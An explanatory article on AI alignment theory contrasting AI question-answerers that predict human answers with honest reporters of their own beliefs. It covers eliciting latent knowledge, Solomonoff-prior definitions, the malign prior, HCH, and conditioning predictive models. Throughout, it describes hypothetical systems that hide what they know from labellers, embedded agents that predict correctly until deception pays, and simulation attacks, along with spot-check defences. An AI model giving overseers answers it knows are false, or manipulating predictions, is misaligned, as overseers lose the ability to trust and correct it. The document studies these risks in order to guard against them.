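# What should a question-answering AI be defined to say: what a human would answer, or what it believes?

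## Two targets for a system that answers questions

A question-answering system is a machine-learning model that takes a question in ordinary language, often with other data such as a document or a video, and outputs an answer. Developers commonly train one on questions that people have answered, using a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the human ones. They then use the model on questions that nobody has answered, so it matters which function from questions to answers the model has learned. The target is the function the developers intend the model to compute.

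Two targets fit this kind of training. A human-answer predictor outputs the answer a specified person would give or, more generally, the answer that the procedure used to label the training data would produce. An honest reporter states in words what the system's own model of the situation implies.

Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, illustrated the difference with an example in 2021. A model receives video of the last few days and answers questions about what comes next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, the developers take older footage, ask people what happened just after it, and store each video with its question and answer. Now suppose that someone is blackmailing Alice. The model predicts her movements well partly because it represents the blackmail, but the labellers have not noticed it. When a user asks whether anyone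 is threatening Alice, a human-answer predictor outputs "no", because that is what the labellers would write, while an honest reporter outputs "yes". The two give the same answer to the train question and to every other training question that the labellers got right, so both score perfectly against those labels.

In Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), the system that predicts human answers has the same information as the honest one. Both are written as three-line programs, and their first two lines are identical. They build a model of the world from the input, then deduce further statements from it. In the third line, the honest system turns the question into a statement in its internal language and reports what the deductions imply about it. The other system treats the question only as a string of characters, looks among the deductions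 for one of the form "the human answers this question with *a*", and outputs *a*.

### What "the right answer" can mean

People use "the right answer" to mean what is true, what the system believes, or what a person would say. Any two of these can differ. In the Alice example, the system's belief happens to be true, so the example doesn't show the difference between truth and belief.

The answer a human would write is sometimes false. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a language model (a system trained to predict how a text continues) what happens if you break a mirror. An early model answers "The mirror is broken," while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The second answer is false, but the advanced model is doing what it was trained to do, since writing that opens with that question often ends with the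 superstition.

The system's belief and the human answer can differ when a camera has been hacked. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano compares a room with a cat in it and a room whose camera an intruder has hacked to show a cat. The system's internal model can distinguish the two. A person who has only the footage cannot, and says in both cases that there is a cat. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a similar example with a diamond. Two worlds produce identical video, so the predicted human answer is "yes" in both, but the honest answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

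An honest answer can be false, because the system's beliefs can be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. A human operator who stages a theft may think of a trick that fools the AI too, and a reporter that honestly states the AI's beliefs will then say the diamond is safe when it is not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty, which is accurately reporting one's beliefs, from truthfulness. In one of its examples, an AI weather reporter has a wind gauge that has jammed at "no wind". If the AI has no information about the jam, its report of a calm day is honest but may be false.

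One can fairly ask whether a machine has beliefs at all. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge is generally accepted, and they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. Some evidence suggests that the word "belief" refers to something stable in current systems. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief about an event from a large number of its responses, then tested how much of that belief's predictive power could be recovered from a single stated probability. The answer was over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. However, the inferred belief comes from the model's own outputs, so the result can't rule out a case like Alice's, in which the relevant information shapes predictions but never appears in any answer.

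### Wanting a target and getting it

People in this debate often conflate the question of which target developers should want (specification) with the question of which target a system will learn from a given training procedure (learning).

Developers can define the human-answer predictor without settling what honesty is, though they need to say whose answer they mean and under what circumstances. It is arguably also the better target for some questions, such as "Is this good art?", which may have no answer apart from the person who gives it. However, it inherits that person's mistakes. Most people want the honest reporter when they ask about Alice, but Christiano has granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. He replied that the contrast with imitation is clear enough without one, because everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated.

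A critic can also point to the vagueness of ordinary language. "No one entered the data centre" is a lie if an intruder came in and wiped the logs, but reasonable if the only visitor was an authorised technician and the question was about a break-in. Christiano and colleagues narrow the problem by counting only failures in which the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it has the information to recognise the error. One example is a claim that the diamond is in the room when a thief has swapped it for a fake. This leaves border cases undefined, but the blackmail of Alice isn't one of them.

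Christiano and colleagues explain why training on easy questions can't be counted on to produce an honest reporter. They find that outcome plausible at first sight, since a model that has already worked out what is going on might most naturally translate that understanding into words. But if the labellers never err, both targets fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the algorithm will learn. If the labellers err even once, the human-answer predictor fits better, because it copies the error.

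Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* had made a more general form of this argument. A person watches a pedestal and presses a button whenever a strawberry is on it, and an AI tries to learn from the button presses what a strawberry is. A causal chain runs from the fruit through the person's eyes and judgement to the finger that presses the button. Suppose the person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A model of everything that leads to a button press can explain that label, but a concept of strawberries can't. The learned concept therefore fits the labels better the closer it is to the button press, provided the AI understands that part of the chain.

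Christiano and colleagues nonetheless regard labelling mistakes as the more tractable of the two problems. They see several ways to reduce or tolerate them, such as penalising an answer only when it is plainly worse than an alternative. They worry more about the tie under perfect labels. The Alignment Research Center discusses one idea for breaking it, which uses the two worlds with identical video. An honest reporter's answers change when the hidden facts change, so one could reward answers that vary more. But a dishonest system can pass that test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that the video allows.

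Keeping the questions apart prevents some bad inferences. If training tends to produce systems that predict human answers, that is a reason to doubt that developers will get honesty easily, but not a reason for them to want imitation. Similarly, an honest reporter would warn Alice's friends, but that does not show how to build one.

### World models, priors and conditioning

A system's world model is its internal representation of what is happening and what will happen. It might assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim that someone has threatened Alice and 0.3 to the claim that she will take the train tonight.

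Translation maps states of the world model to statements in human language. The vault AI of Christiano and colleagues may store what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), while people think in terms of places. If the vault runs from 0 to 10 metres along each axis, translation maps a diamond at (4, 7, 1) to "inside the vault" and one at (400, 7, 1) to "outside". This map is short, but it may be very long when there is a world-model mismatch, meaning the system and the human divide the world into different kinds of things.

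A learning algorithm starts with many candidate models. The prior is the weight each candidate has before any data come in. A candidate's description length is the number of bits in its shortest specification. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the weight, so a candidate 3 bits longer than another starts with an eighth of the other's weight. Conditioning means discarding the candidates that disagree with an observation and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. If three candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an observation eliminates the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

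An example from Astral Codex Ten combines all of this. A system trained on questions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement, where the correct answer is always "Nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious", may learn to give that answer to every question. Adding a question about putting a fork in an electrical socket, where that answer is wrong, eliminates this constant rule. With invented description lengths, the weights change as follows.

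| Candidate | Length | Prior weight | After the socket question | After one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing; just superstition" to everything | 8 bits | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-answer predictor | 10 bits | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Honest reporter | 13 bits | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |

Each candidate has a different question-answer relation, the rule for which answer goes with which question in a given situation. Conditioning on recorded answers narrows down the possible relations, but only until the socket question. Another million correctly labelled questions would leave the odds between the two remaining candidates at 8 to 1, because both give the same answers to all of them.

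The wrong label in the last column might be a "no" to the question about threats against Alice, and eliminating the honest reporter over it is harsh. A less strict rule assumes that one yes-or-no label in a hundred is wrong, and down-weights a candidate that disagrees with a label instead of discarding it. A single wrong label then lowers the honest reporter's weight relative to the predictor by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Even if the lengths in the table were swapped, so that the honest reporter started 8 to 1 ahead, one such mistake would put it behind. With a lead of thousands of bits, it would stay ahead after hundreds of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on which candidate has the shorter description and by how much.

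### Names for the two targets

Authors have given the two targets several names.

| Where the names occur | Human-answer predictor | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's account of the Alice example | instrumental model | intended model |
| *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* | HumanAnswer | IntendedAnswer |
| *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* | mimicry embedding | honest embedding |
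| Christiano and colleagues | human simulator | direct translator |

The final pair has lasted best, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses it. The names in a column are similar in meaning but not identical. Christiano's instrumental model predicts whatever goes into the training set, including accidental errors, so it would label the scarf a strawberry when there is a banana peel on the floor. HumanAnswer is what an idealised person would infer from the observations, without such errors, but neither it nor the instrumental model's answer would reveal the hacked camera.

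### Where the positions part

Some researchers would aim for the human-answer predictor because it is a target they can define. They hope to reduce its mistakes by choosing whom it predicts, such as someone better informed or someone who has had longer to think. Christiano and colleagues want the honest reporter and look for a training strategy that produces one however the system represents the world. Arbital suggests a third approach, which treats human answers as evidence about an underlying cause and tries to make the system learn that cause rather than the answers themselves. Friedl and colleagues also want honesty, but they prove that no training strategy can guarantee it using feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if that feedback is perfect during training.

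These positions conflict on four points. The first is whether any human, however well chosen, would give the answers that matter. If no amount of thought about the footage would reveal the blackmail, predicting a more thoughtful viewer does not help Alice, though predicting one with access to her letters might. The second is whether "what the system believes" is definite enough to serve as a target outside clear-cut cases. The last two concern learning. One is which target has the shorter description once the system already contains a detailed model of people, and the other is whether developers can break the tie between the two targets using answers alone or would have to look at the system's internal workings.

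## Defining a human's answer by conditioning on recorded examples

The best argument for aiming at a human-answer predictor is that developers can define one mathematically. "What this person would answer" refers to behaviour, so the definition need not mention truth, belief or honesty. Developers can also check a predictor directly by asking the person the same question and comparing the answers.

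Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that builds this check into ordinary use. For each question, the program asks the person with probability 1% and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. Over 10,000 questions, about 100 go to the person. A predictor that gets one answer in twenty wrong has a 0.6% chance of matching the person on all 100. The check is much weaker against rare errors, since a single wrong answer among the 10,000 has a 99% chance of going unchecked. It also tests only whether the predictor agrees with the person, so a predictor that says nobody is blackmailing Alice will pass if the person hasn't noticed the blackmail.

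Behaviour is also easier to determine than the preferences behind it. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that what people do does not determine what they want. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and doing it badly, or trying to lose and doing it well. Favouring simpler explanations does not identify the right one, because some wrong combinations of goals and planning ability are about as simple as the right combination. A system that only has to predict the next move does not need to choose between the two explanations, since both predict the same move.

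### The construction

In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano describes the core idea as putting a person in a box and modeling them with "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". He used versions of this idea in several proposals. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution. His later post *Safe AI from question-answering* also starts by defining "the user" from concrete examples, then adds a long period of simulated deliberation.

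The construction starts by recording a person answering questions at a terminal. For each question, the developers store the input *x* and the answer *a*. The input has to include everything the person has seen so far, because people's answers depend on the earlier questions they remember.

The developers then define a prior over programs, called the Solomonoff prior. They choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and give each program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(*p*). They encode programs so that no program forms the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below one. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents the method built on this prior as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates.

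The developers then condition on the record by discarding every program that gets even one recorded answer wrong. Call the record *D* and the set of surviving programs *S*(*D*). For a new question *x*, the probability of the answer *a* is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that output *a*:

$$P(a \mid x, D) = \frac{\sum_{p \in S(D),\; p(x)=a} 2^{-\ell(p)}}{\sum_{p \in S(D),\; p(x)\ \text{is an answer}} 2^{-\ell(p)}}$$

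The person's answer to *x* is defined as the *a* with the highest probability. Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 20, 21 and 23 bits, so their weights are in the ratio 8:4:1. If the shortest outputs "no" and the other two output "yes", then "no" has a probability of 8/13, or about 62%, and is the defined answer.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the definition can give less weight to a program that fails to predict a recorded answer, as with the wrong labels earlier. Each program outputs probabilities instead of a single answer, and its weight becomes 2^−ℓ(*p*) multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the recorded answers. A program that gives each recorded answer a probability of 0.9 is penalized about 0.15 bits per question.

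### A definition that nobody can run

*Safe AI from question-answering* states explicitly that the specification provides no efficient way to find a model of the user. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and a model of a person is presumably much longer than 1,000 bits. Faster computers would not be enough, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them. A developer waiting for a program to produce the first recorded answer therefore cannot always know whether it ever will.

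A definition can be useful even if nobody can evaluate it. In *Learning and logic*, Christiano considers a program *f* that is easy to write down but too slow to run, and a learner that must find a *y* for which *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1. Although the goal is exact, the learner can use ordinary evidence to pursue it, just as someone can learn from experience that a calculator is a good guide to arithmetic. Similarly, a system might read a person's letters and estimate what the formula would give for a new question without running any of the candidate programs. The formula defines what the system is estimating. *Safe AI from question-answering* assumes a system that takes a mathematical statement and outputs a probability, so developers could give it the formula as a question.

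It is much less clear how to train such a system. Developers could train it on statements simple enough to verify and hope that it performs as well on hard ones. In *Learning and logic*, Christiano is sceptical of this and would be "completely unsurprised" if models that did well on easy statements behaved pathologically on very hard ones. Developers could instead train the system on people's best guesses about the hard statements, but it would then estimate those guesses rather than the quantity the formula defines.

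Christiano's tentative alternative uses two learners. One assigns probabilities to statements, and the other looks for inconsistencies among them. Suppose the first gives 0.7 to "the person answers yes", 0.3 to "the person answers yes and it is raining" and 0.2 to "the person answers yes and it is not raining". The last two should add up to 0.7 but come to 0.5, so the first learner is penalized. However, there are always more inconsistencies to find. The first learner becomes consistent only on the kinds of statement that the second tends to pick, and these may have no bearing on the person's answer. Christiano considered the scheme useless unless this problem could be fixed, and he knew of no easy way to fix it.

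### What 500 answers settle

Suppose the record contains 500 of a person's yes-or-no answers, all from before 2030. A model of the person takes *L* bits. A second program is the same model with a 40-bit exception that reverses every answer from 2030 onwards. Assume the person would answer "no" to some question in 2030.

| Program | Length | After 500 answers | Answer in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10 bits | Eliminated | Yes |
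| Model of the person | *L* bits | Survives | No |
| Same model, reversed from 2030 | *L* + 40 bits | Survives | Yes |
| List of the 500 answers, then always "yes" | About 550 bits | Survives | Yes |

The first "no" in the record eliminates "always yes", as the socket question eliminated the constant answer about superstition, but the record can't eliminate the exception. The model of the person starts with 2^40 times the weight of its altered copy, or about 1.1 trillion to 1, and no number of answers from before 2030 changes those odds. The observations determine what a surviving program outputs on the recorded questions, and the prior has to determine the rest. Here the prior works well, because it overwhelmingly favours the program in which the person doesn't suddenly change.

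The last row is a more immediate problem. A program can store the 500 answers as a list, without representing the person. If a model of the person takes a million bits, the list is shorter by more than 999,000 bits, so it dominates the prediction for 2030. Each extra yes-or-no answer lengthens the list by at most one bit, so the record would need roughly a million answers before the model of the person could become the shorter program. Full sentences carry more information than a yes or a no, so a record of everything the person types would reach that point with fewer questions.

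Conditioning works better if the person keeps answering questions and the developers keep adding the answers to the record. Suppose the developers always predict the answer backed by more than half of the surviving weight. Whenever they are wrong, conditioning on the true answer eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. The total weight starts at no more than one, and a correct *L*-bit model of the person always keeps its weight of 2^−*L*, so there can be at most *L* wrong predictions, however many questions follow. For a million-bit model, that allows up to a million wrong predictions. This bound only covers questions that the person goes on to answer. If the record closes after 500 answers, there is no guarantee that the next prediction will be right.

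The prior's contribution also depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine whose built-in instructions reverse all answers from 2030, a program might need 40 bits to switch the reversal off. The odds then become 2^40 to 1 in favour of the wrong program, and a record that ends before 2030 cannot correct them. Defenders of the prior usually reply that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. To the separate objection that the prior is uncomputable, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), argues that these replies are in tension, because the computable approximations do not always converge. The appeal to convergence fails anyway for a definition based on a closed record, because no more data will arrive. In practice, developers could choose a standard programming language before they collect any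 answers. A strange exception for this particular person would probably not get into such a language by accident, though this practical defence is not a proof.

### When the shortest program is not a model of the person

The calculation for 2030 assumed that the main hypothesis left after conditioning on the examples would be a model of the person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, gave several reasons to doubt this. One is that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mainly of that description. In that case, the developers will have learned nothing about the person in particular.

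Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists programs that could all predict what someone types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning of time. A program's weight under the prior depends only on its length, not its running time, so the third isn't penalized for simulating billions of years of history. The universe's initial conditions are probably simpler to describe than the complete state of the Earth at some later date, though the program must also specify where in the universe the person's typing is. Xu expects this to take a lot of bits, but thinks the universe program could still be the shortest.

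Such a program would reproduce the record perfectly and still define the person poorly. If the person falls ill after question 500 and a colleague takes over the keyboard, a program that outputs whatever is typed will give the colleague's answers. Hypothetical questions cause more trouble. In a program that simulates the universe, the simulated person already receives the real questions, so the program can reproduce the record while ignoring its input. Given a question nobody asked, it may output the person's answer to the next question they were really asked.

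A universe program that does respond to its input needs a rule for inserting a new question into the simulated world. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the simulated physics in a world model never determines how inputs enter the world or what counts as an output. One rule might change the text on the person's screen, and another might change the mind of the colleague who writes the questions. Both rules fit the recorded examples, but they can lead to different answers.

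Developers could try to exclude universe programs by changing the prior. Christiano thought that different measures of complexity, or more specific models of computation, might solve some of the hazards, but that the problems did not seem easy to solve in general. For example, the prior could penalise programs for running time. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, even 10^120 steps add only about 400 bits, which is trivial if simulating the universe saves thousands. A penalty proportional to running time would exclude the universe programs, but might also favour a crude, fast caricature of the person over an accurate model.

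### Agents who control the record

Christiano also considered a powerful agent that simulates the person and, with far greater resources, may be able to determine what the person will say. If it can alter the person's surroundings, it can control the results of the whole recording without the person noticing. A sufficiently sophisticated subject might also realise that others are trying to specify its behaviour, and might then shape its answers to influence them.

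The arithmetic of the 40-bit exception may not protect against this, because Xu thinks a program could predict accurately until the record ends and then give misleading answers without needing extra bits for the switch. A short program could describe a simple universe in which intelligent agents evolve. These agents might work out that someone elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision, and decide to predict the record correctly until a wrong answer serves their goals. Their plan adds nothing to the program's length because it follows from the rules of their universe. Xu guesses that such a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. He puts the information that picks out an important decision made with the prior at a million bytes or more, which leaves ample room for further details that make the agents more likely to interfere.

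Cohen and Hutter reply that the program with agents is longer than an obvious alternative without them. To match a person's record, the agents have to choose it from some range of worlds worth influencing, but a program could sample from that range directly. Finding the right person within the range takes the same number of bits in both cases, so the agents appear to be an unnecessary addition. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with agents were simpler, we should believe that something similar was producing our own experiences.

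The dispute therefore depends on whether "worlds that such agents would want to influence" can be described more briefly by way of the agents or without them. Nobody has calculated either length. Xu's byte counts give a rough idea of how simple a universe with agents can be, but they do not measure the length of a description that leaves the agents out.

Other critics have questioned different steps. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the agents could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it, because they would seem to need a way to understand it that takes less computing power than using it. Someone replied in the same discussion that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem almost always vary widely in efficiency. Cole Wyeth used to think that if ideal reasoning takes the possibility of simulators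 seriously, people should too, and that it makes no sense to call this an attack. He reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he has partly given up that view. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. If he is right, developers cannot escape it just by replacing the prior.

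The problem is worse when the record is closed. While a person keeps answering questions, the agents lose weight each time they deviate, as soon as the true answer comes in. If the definition uses only the first 500 answers, the agents can behave perfectly for those 500 questions and then deviate without losing any weight.

Christiano's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes a version of the problem that doesn't involve other universes. A system called A performs tasks by predicting what its user would do, and 1% of the time a human does the task instead. A receives a message urging it to run a program, P. This program creates *N* copies of A, and for each copy, another program takes the place of the human and responds to the message by running P. The real user would delete the message. But if A is probably one of the copies, the accurate prediction is that "the human" will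 run P.

Let ε be the probability that someone has already launched such an attack. Under one way of counting the copies, A runs P with a probability of at least ε*N*/(ε*N* + 1), which is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and *N* is a billion. Under another way of reasoning, A disregards the simulations. It is uncertain which of these a trained system would do, and defining its task as "predict the human" doesn't determine which.

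Christiano suggests several fixes. Developers could train A to assume that it is running on one particular computer, by running copies elsewhere and later deleting them, but an attacker might simulate the entire training process, including that computer. They could also define the target with an explicit program, such as an emulation of the user's brain. But if the emulation takes too much compute to run often, A has to rely on its beliefs about what the emulation would output, and a simulator might manipulate those beliefs. Finally, they could run a million systems that share corrections, so that when humans correct a few of them, the rest learn from it before doing much damage.

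A watchdog system could also ask the user about any action with more than a 0.0001% chance that the user would judge it a critical failure. It would then ask even if it was almost certain that it was in a simulation, provided it left about a one-in-a-million chance that it was not, which corresponds to the evidence in 20 coin flips. Christiano had the most hope for understanding how systems reason, so that developers could build ones that recognise they might have simulated copies and still imitate the user. He saw no reliable way to rule the problem out, but he expected people to solve it eventually and thought it probably wasn't a reason to abandon the approach.

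The shared corrections and the watchdog both need a real person who can still answer, so they can protect a system in use but not a formula whose only evidence is a finished record.

### Questions unlike those in the record

A model can also go wrong without interference, because a new question is very different from the recorded ones. *Safe AI from question-answering* raises this problem for a definition in which a hypothetical user deliberates for a very long time in an artificial environment. Nothing in that user's experience would resemble ordinary life, and they might become convinced that they were in a simulation and start to behave erratically. Nobody could run the process to find out, so the definition couldn't be tested and there would be no training data for the questions that matter most. Christiano found this troubling but not fatal, and thought a failure would probably be harmless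 because the system just wouldn't work.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argues that the fragility of minds makes it easier to specify a person precisely. He is responding to a related worry that the task might be hopeless if a small mistake in a simulated brain ruins its behaviour. Because a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions, observations of the person quickly rule it out. He compares the brain to a computer, where flipping random bits in memory can make it malfunction but hardly affects anyone's predictions about a computer whose bits are left unchanged.

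His argument holds when errors are widespread. If a faulty model disagrees with the person on one question in twenty, its chance of matching them on all of 500 randomly chosen questions is about one in 140 billion. If it disagrees on one in 10,000, that chance is 95%. A model that fails only in situations absent from the record is certain to match every recorded answer. Fragility therefore helps to eliminate models that are broken in general, but not one that matches the person in the office and differs from them after a thousand years of simulated thought.

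In the same thread, Christiano recommends a less demanding definition. Developers should use a model of someone's mind to obtain an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", rather than a full description of that person's values. The instruction should include advice to ask people when the time comes. A rough model is more likely to get this instruction right than to give a correct and complete account of what is good, and the people asked later can still correct a mistake.

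## Predicting a human who has thought longer or knows more

A perfect predictor of an ordinary person repeats that person's mistakes, so people who want the AI to predict a human's answer usually choose a hypothetical human. This might be someone who has thought for a thousand years, someone with unlimited help, or a researcher in a world where research is further along.

### A user who deliberates at great length

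*Safe AI from question-answering* applies this idea to an AI that acts. The AI chooses between only two actions at a time, but it can produce any message through a series of these choices. Before each choice, it asks a question-answering system which action the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. It then takes the action to which the system assigns the higher probability.

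Christiano assumes that the question-answering system's answers are never predictably worse than a reference human's, meaning that nobody can pick a distribution of questions on which they would expect the human to guess right more often. He also assumes that the system's language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation, so developers can pose the question as a formula and define the user from recorded examples.

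The formula also has to define "at great length", so developers specify a simple interactive environment in which the hypothetical user can work for as long as they like. The user might become smarter, simulate a civilisation, develop new branches of science and trace the consequences of each action before outputting 0 or 1. The user could also tell the AI to rewrite its own code, so the developers have to settle very few philosophical questions in advance.

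To prove something about this AI, Christiano assumes that the user ends by assigning each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks one of the two answers at random, with probabilities that differ by as much as the utilities do. If one action leads to an outcome with utility 0.8 and the other to an outcome with utility 0.6, the user picks the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%. The utility of an action depends partly on what the AI will do afterwards.

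### Why a better agent needs better answers

Call this AI A, and let B be any other AI. An answer is correct if it matches the deliberating user's. Christiano's theorem is that if the deliberating user would rate the results of running B above those of running A, then B gives more correct answers than A to the questions that come up when B is run.

The proof considers what happens if B makes the first *k* of *n* decisions and A makes the rest. Call the utility of the result *V*ₖ, so that *V*₀ is the utility of running A throughout and *V*ₙ is the utility of running B throughout. Now take decision *k*, when B has made all the earlier ones. If B also makes this one before A takes over, the result is worth *V*ₖ. If A takes over immediately, it is worth *V*ₖ₋₁. By the user's rule, B's choice is therefore more likely to be correct than A's by exactly *V*ₖ − *V*ₖ₋₁. Adding up all the decisions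 gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[P(B \text{ is right at } k)-P(A \text{ is right at } k)\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(V_k-V_{k-1})=V_n-V_0$$

This is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

Suppose the AI has to decide whether to read Alice's letters and then whether to warn her. A does neither, which is worth 0.3, while B does both, which is worth 0.9. If B reads the letters and A then takes over, Alice loses her privacy and gets no warning, which is worth 0.2.

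| Decision | Utility after B's choice | Utility after A's choice | B is right | A is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letters? | 0.2 | 0.3 | 45% | 55% | −0.1 |
| Warn Alice? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 85% | 15% | +0.7 |

The differences add up to 0.6, the gap between 0.9 and 0.3. On a question picked at random from these two, B is right 65% of the time and A 35%. A is more likely to be right about the letters, because reading them is pointless if A is not going to act on them.

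Suppose B makes its decisions by asking the reference human to guess what the deliberating user would say. If B did better than A, the human would guess right more often than the question-answering system on some set of questions, which the first assumption rules out. So A does at least as well as an agent that follows the human's guesses.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the assumption is only approximately true. If the system can be worse than the human by an average of 0.01 percentage points per decision, the possible loss over 10,000 decisions is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, the whole utility scale. The theorem also takes the deliberating user's verdict as the standard of correctness, so it can't show that the verdict is good. Christiano accepts that the proposal is only as good as the deliberation and the model of the user.

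### A person who can consult copies

HCH replaces one enormous deliberation with many short ones. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a question-answering machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. If H(*q*, M) is the person's answer to question *q* when they can consult machine M, the definition is

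$$\text{HCH}(q)=H(q,\text{HCH})$$

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Someone asks HCH whether the player to move can win from a pile of four. The person in HCH thinks only one move ahead and leaves the rest to copies of themselves.

| Stones left | Questions to copies | Answer: can the player to move win? |
|---|---|---|
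| 4 | What about 3? What about 2? | Yes, by taking one stone and leaving 3 |
| 3 | What about 2? What about 1? | No, because either move leaves the opponent a win |
| 2 | None | Yes, by taking both |
| 1 | None | Yes, by taking it |

Christiano makes the same argument about chess in *Implementing our considered judgment*, which gives the person a few days for each question. A person who could never work out the whole game can still judge it perfectly by asking about the position after each possible move. They can also get the result of any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory by running one step and asking a copy of themselves for the result of the rest. For messier questions, they can ask which method to use, what they have overlooked and whether an argument has a flaw.

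Christiano thought HCH was the best precisely specified model available of "a human's enlightened judgment", although he called it "pretty problematic" and said there were few contenders. Its main attraction is that it leaves little undefined. Developers need to specify how one person behaves during a few days at a computer, which they can come much closer to recording than a thousand years of thought. They don't need a theory of wisdom, because the person decides how to approach each question.

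But the equation doesn't always determine the answer. It does in the stone game, because each question is about a smaller pile, so the questions eventually stop. If the person instead asks a copy the original question and repeats its answer, "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation. Chess positions can recur, so a careless person might ask questions that lead back to the original one and accept any result for a game that is really a draw. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one solution if answers can be random, but there may be several.

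Christiano worried that one of the solutions could be a virus, an answer that makes anyone who reads it give the same answer to their own question. He thought it was unlikely to take over completely, because people can answer some questions directly. He also suggested checking every step for errors or, if that failed, asking only questions that can't lead back to themselves.

Checking an answer is harder with copies of one person than with a group of different people. If three independent advisers each make a mistake 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three copies of one person who receive the same question in the same circumstances will tend to make the same mistake. To catch it, the person has to approach the problem in different ways, and some blind spots may affect every approach.

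A more basic doubt is whether consulting copies makes the person wise at all. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old, whose views on political economy would not improve with any number of four-year-old helpers. Christiano replied that an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer. He thought there was a good chance that this puts adults, unlike the child, above some threshold. The threshold is fairly clear in chess, because the child would still play terribly and an adult would probably play perfectly. Nobody has shown where it is for politics or ethics, but Christiano thought the result would probably be at least much wiser than the person alone.

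### Conditioning on the right observations

Developers may not have to specify the deliberation themselves if a model can predict a setting where it would happen. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how to use a predictive model safely if nobody finds a way to extract what the model knows. They suggest treating a large language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including what people write online and what the developers collect.

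Developers then condition the model on an observation, usually by putting it in the prompt. The model infers which states of the world would make that observation likely, and predicts what else the camera would show in those worlds. For example, the developers might supply the start of a research project and ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to predict what the researcher would discover during that year. Conditioning here selects among possible worlds, whereas in the earlier definition of a person it selected among programs.

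Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version of this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is probably what an article with that title would contain. When they labelled the document a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote as if it were presenting a real solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or a prediction of what someone claiming success would write.

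This uncertainty arises because developers can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. To make the model predict a genuine textbook, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a hoax would be unlikely to produce. For example, the textbook might stay online for several days that don't include April 1st, and receive detailed technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers.

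### When the likeliest author is an AI

Asking a model for better work can change whose writing it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but a sufficiently strong game in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model asked for brilliant research may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might try to manipulate the reader. The prediction could be dangerous even if the model is no smarter than a person, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

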